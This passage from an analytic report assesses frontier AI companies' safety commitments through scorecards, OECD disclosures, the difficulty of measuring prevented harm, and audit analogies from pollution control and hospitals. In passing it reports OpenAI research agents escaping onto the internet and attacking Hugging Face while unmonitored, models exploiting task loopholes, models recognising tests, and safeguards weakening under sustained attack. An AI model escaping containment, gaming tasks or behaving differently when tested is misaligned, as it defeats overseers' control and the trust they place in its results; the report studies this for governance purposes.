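Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so a single yes-or-no decision separates OpenAI's score from Anthropic's 80%. Since the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their decisions, the study is more reliable for separating strong companies from weak ones than for ranking companies with similar scores.

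The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September 2023 scored 45%. Signing early may have led companies to do more, but companies already doing most of this work also had the least to lose by signing first. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it and whether they would have taken those steps anyway.

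Some companies have published their own accounts of their compliance, and the researchers dispute parts of them. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information shared beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that it covered AI systems. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, released before the 2025 summit in Paris, lists many steps the company had taken to meet its Bletchley and Seoul commitments, but no shortfalls.

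### How much the frameworks promise

A company can fully comply with its policy and still achieve little if the policy is undemanding. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI measured how much companies commit to in the twelve published frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, giving more credit to commitments worded with "will" than to those worded with "may consider". The criteria are based on the risk management framework by Campos and others, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

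Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Even this combined framework would score only slightly above half, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The 54% is more useful as a target because at least one company has already accepted each provision, although nobody has shown that one company could implement all of them together.

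Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not already listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The White House accord, with its checking teams and board committees, addresses this gap more directly than the other two.

SaferAI has a stake in these results because, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Three of the study's six researchers also helped write the standard behind the criteria. The scores measure only whether a framework contains a process, so a company that sets a capability threshold far too high can score as well as one that sets it sensibly. The study also scored a version of Anthropic's policy from before the company dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

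### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers practice as well as policy. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

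The table sets the three studies side by side for the companies that appear in at least two of them, along with Mistral.

| Company | White House promises kept, on public evidence | Strength of framework | 2026 index (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
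| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
| Mistral | – | No published framework | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% measure different things. The 83% means that the company had published some evidence for most of the actions it promised in 2023, and the 33% means that its framework falls well short of a standard taken from older industries. All three studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two, but the studies aren't fully independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, and all three rely mostly on what companies publish.

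The panel found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model assessed, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use, and it indicated that outside testers had finished only after staff were already using the model widely. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

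Mistral objected to its grade, telling Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can build in the controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection is partly fair. One indicator, for example, covers protection against fine-tuning that removes safeguards, which a company can hardly provide once it has published the weights. But Mistral also hadn't published the framework it promised at Seoul or answered the institute's survey, both of which a company can do while publishing its weights.

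Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This indicator measures agreement with a policy position more than safety practice. The panel's factual findings, such as the lack of uplift trials, depend much less on its members' views than the letter grades do.

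### What public documents miss

A low score can mean that a company didn't take a measure or that it didn't disclose it. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no point for having a programme to detect insider threats. Less than two months after the study's cutoff for evidence, OpenAI wrote that it had made significant investments in insider threat safeguards. It may well have had those safeguards when it was scored. OpenAI could have earned the point by adding a sentence to a public document, without changing how it protected its weights.

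Companies also have some good reasons to keep details private. For example, a full description of how a developer guards its weights would help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories never promised to publish evidence of compliance. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* noted that the Seoul signatories did promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, so it is fairer to count their silence against them.

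High scores can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June. OpenAI's agents had already escaped onto the internet by then, but no outside grader could have known. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

Outsiders can use public documents to tell when a company has broken a promise to publish something. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public description of a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, published a month after Grok 4, omitted those thresholds. Most other promises concern work inside the company, so only someone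 with access can tell whether they were broken.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that frontier laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. As a result, scorecards based on documents may measure a company's willingness to publish even more than they do now.

### Answering the OECD's questions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code. Companies volunteer to answer a standard questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers on its website. The first section of the questionnaire covers how a company identifies and tests for risks, and the second covers how it manages those risks and protects information.

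OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how much the level of detail can vary from one answer to the next. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs on testing and reported that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had worked on GPT-4o before its launch. It answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks, but gave no example. When asked about its use of independent experts, it referred readers to its answer on testing.

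In its April 2025 answer on secure testing, OpenAI wrote that it tests some unreleased models in environments with restricted access, audit logs and security monitoring. Those measures mainly keep unauthorised people out, and OpenAI did not mention any for keeping a model contained. It also wrote that it monitored advanced agents in real time through pipelines that enforce safe behaviour. Fifteen months later, it was not monitoring the research model that broke into Hugging Face. The answer may have been accurate for the agents OpenAI had in mind at the time, but a government that relied on it in 2026 would have misunderstood OpenAI's practices.

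The published submission contains OpenAI's answers and links, but no score or comment from a reviewer. The OECD summarised companies' disclosures in a September 2025 report, which lets readers compare the companies' claims but not check whether they are true. The institute's index counts participation in the reporting process as an indicator, so a company can gain credit for submitting unverified answers.

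The OECD is piloting version 2.0 of the framework, and it isn't yet clear what the new version changes. Checking a sample of answers against companies' internal records would improve the framework more than adding questions would. Even without such checks, dated updates would help, because companies revise their practices often. OpenAI, for example, replaced its Preparedness Framework on the same day its submission appeared.

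### Why the effect on harm is hard to estimate

To estimate how much harm a policy prevents, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Severe harms are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose the industry averaged two severe incidents a year and safety frameworks reduced that to one. Researchers would need about 23 years of records before the change and another 23 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and AI models would change greatly over that time.

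Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because those with detailed policies also tend to have more capable models, more users and better monitoring. They are therefore likely to attract and find more misuse, and a researcher who only counted reported cases might conclude that good policies make misuse worse. Anthropic, for example, ranks first in two of the three scorecards and also reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

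Misusers can also switch models. In the payment-fraud example, the model's help adds $7,500 of harm a year for each criminal group, and safeguards deny that help to 160 groups, which prevents $1.2 million of harm a year. If half of those groups get equally good help from a competitor's model, the safeguards prevent only $0.6 million, although the developer still records 160 blocked groups.

Switching distorts comparisons between the two companies even more. Harm done with the first company's model falls by $1.2 million, while harm done with the competitor's model rises by $0.6 million. A researcher who treated the competitor as an unaffected control group would conclude that the safeguards prevented $1.8 million in harm, three times the true figure of $0.6 million.

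Even without switching, prevented harm is hard to observe. A developer can count the requests its model refused, but it doesn't know what the people who made them would have done with an answer. Some were curious, some were testing the system, and some would have failed anyway. If a refusal did stop an attack, there is no victim to report it.

A framework affects harm only through the safeguards and decisions it leads to, and a company might have built the same classifier without a framework because its business customers wanted one or because it feared lawsuits. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also says that many frameworks don't explicitly connect a model's capabilities to their possible effects in the world. Without that connection, it is hard to know which harms should have fallen if the framework worked.

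Researchers could get better evidence on common, less serious misuse. A developer could apply a new fraud filter to a randomly chosen half of its accounts for a month, then count how many confirmed frauds investigators trace to each half. It would have to keep linked accounts in the same half, or criminals would switch to their accounts without the filter. It would also need help from banks and police, since most victims never contact the developer. The study would measure the filter's effect on fraud committed with that company's model, but it would miss fraud by criminals who switched to another company's model.

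Deliberately leaving half of the accounts without safeguards against biological weapons misuse would be indefensible. Researchers could instead study accidents, such as an hour when a classifier stopped working, and compare requests before, during and after. That could show whether misusers notice and exploit a gap. It would probably show nothing about actual attacks, which are too rare and take too long to prepare.

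New laws are of limited use as natural experiments. A developer that writes a safety protocol for New York's RAISE Act will probably use it everywhere, which would leave researchers with no unaffected state to compare with New York.

### What the available evidence can establish

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test of a safeguard | Anthropic's classifier trials | How many attacks from a known set the safeguard stops | How many real attackers would find another method or another model |
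| Uplift trial | The Boston trial with 153 novices | How much certain models helped those people with those tasks | The effect of newer models, or on experts |
| Detected misuse | GTG-1002 | That this kind of misuse happens and that monitoring can find it | How much misuse went unnoticed, and what the attackers did after losing access |
| Incident | The Hugging Face attack | That particular controls failed, and how | How often such controls fail |
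| Replay | OpenAI's test on recordings of that attack | That new monitoring would have flagged a known event | Whether it would catch an unfamiliar one, and whether staff would act |

Controlled tests provide the best causal evidence because testers can run the same attack with and without a safeguard, a comparison researchers lack in the real world. But the tests measure only blocked answers. To work out how much harm this prevents, researchers must estimate how many people would have used those answers and how many would have succeeded, and those estimates are far less certain than the test results.

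AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can recognise a test, which makes tests of how a model behaves less reliable. A safeguard separate from the model, such as a classifier, is less exposed to this problem than training meant to make the model behave well.

Outside tests can at least show whether companies with better policies have better-behaved models. The security company Gray Swan recently launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes instead of completing the task 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7 did slightly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although xAI's policies score far worse than Google's.

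That comparison is rough because the tracker appeared months after the institute's grades and companies sell several models with different strengths. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. A company's overall grade is therefore a poor guide to how one of its models will behave on a particular test. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test that allows one attempt per question would miss.

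Incidents are most useful for disproving claims. If a company says its models can't escape its test environment, one escape disproves the claim. A year without a known escape is only weak evidence for it, because the company may have missed one. Even a well-documented escape doesn't show that the framework as a whole made no difference, since it may have prevented others.

The evidence that frameworks affect companies' decisions is better. For example, OpenAI delayed its largest training run when Astra approached the Critical threshold, but the Hugging Face attack had given the company another strong reason to be careful. Nobody can yet say how much harm the delay prevented.

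### Pollution audits and hospital reports

Researchers have studied outside audits more rigorously in other industries. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements.

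Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was compliant. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, so the experiment links better auditing to less harm, a link no AI study has shown.

The comparison is strongest on incentives, because AI developers also choose their assessors and sometimes pay them. The result is therefore a good reason to have someone else choose and pay the assessors. It also suggests that the accord's requirement to hire an auditor could achieve little if a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

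The comparison is weaker in other ways. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, while AI assessors have no agreed measure of misalignment or misuse risk. Plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could punish them. The researchers could randomly divide hundreds of plants into groups, but there are only a few frontier developers.

In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared the harm that medical reviewers had found in patients' records with the incidents that hospital staff had reported. Staff had reported only about 14% of the cases, partly because they misunderstood which events counted as harm.

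AI developers have the same weakness. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages weeks before the Hugging Face attack without understanding what they meant. But developers keep detailed logs, so an outside team could repeat the hospital study. The team would search a random sample of agent sessions for incidents and check how many the company had already recorded. This would work for common problems, such as agents exceeding their permissions, but would almost certainly miss the rare events that matter most.

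The hospital study measured how much harm went unreported, so it doesn't show that more reporting makes patients safer. Aviation is the usual example of an industry that became safer by learning from its accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that frontier AI can rely on the same approach, because some of its harms could be global or irreversible, its capabilities can change quickly, and a model might hide what it can do. Their objection is strongest for catastrophes. Escapes from test environments are closer to aviation's near misses, since companies have survived several and changed their controls afterwards.
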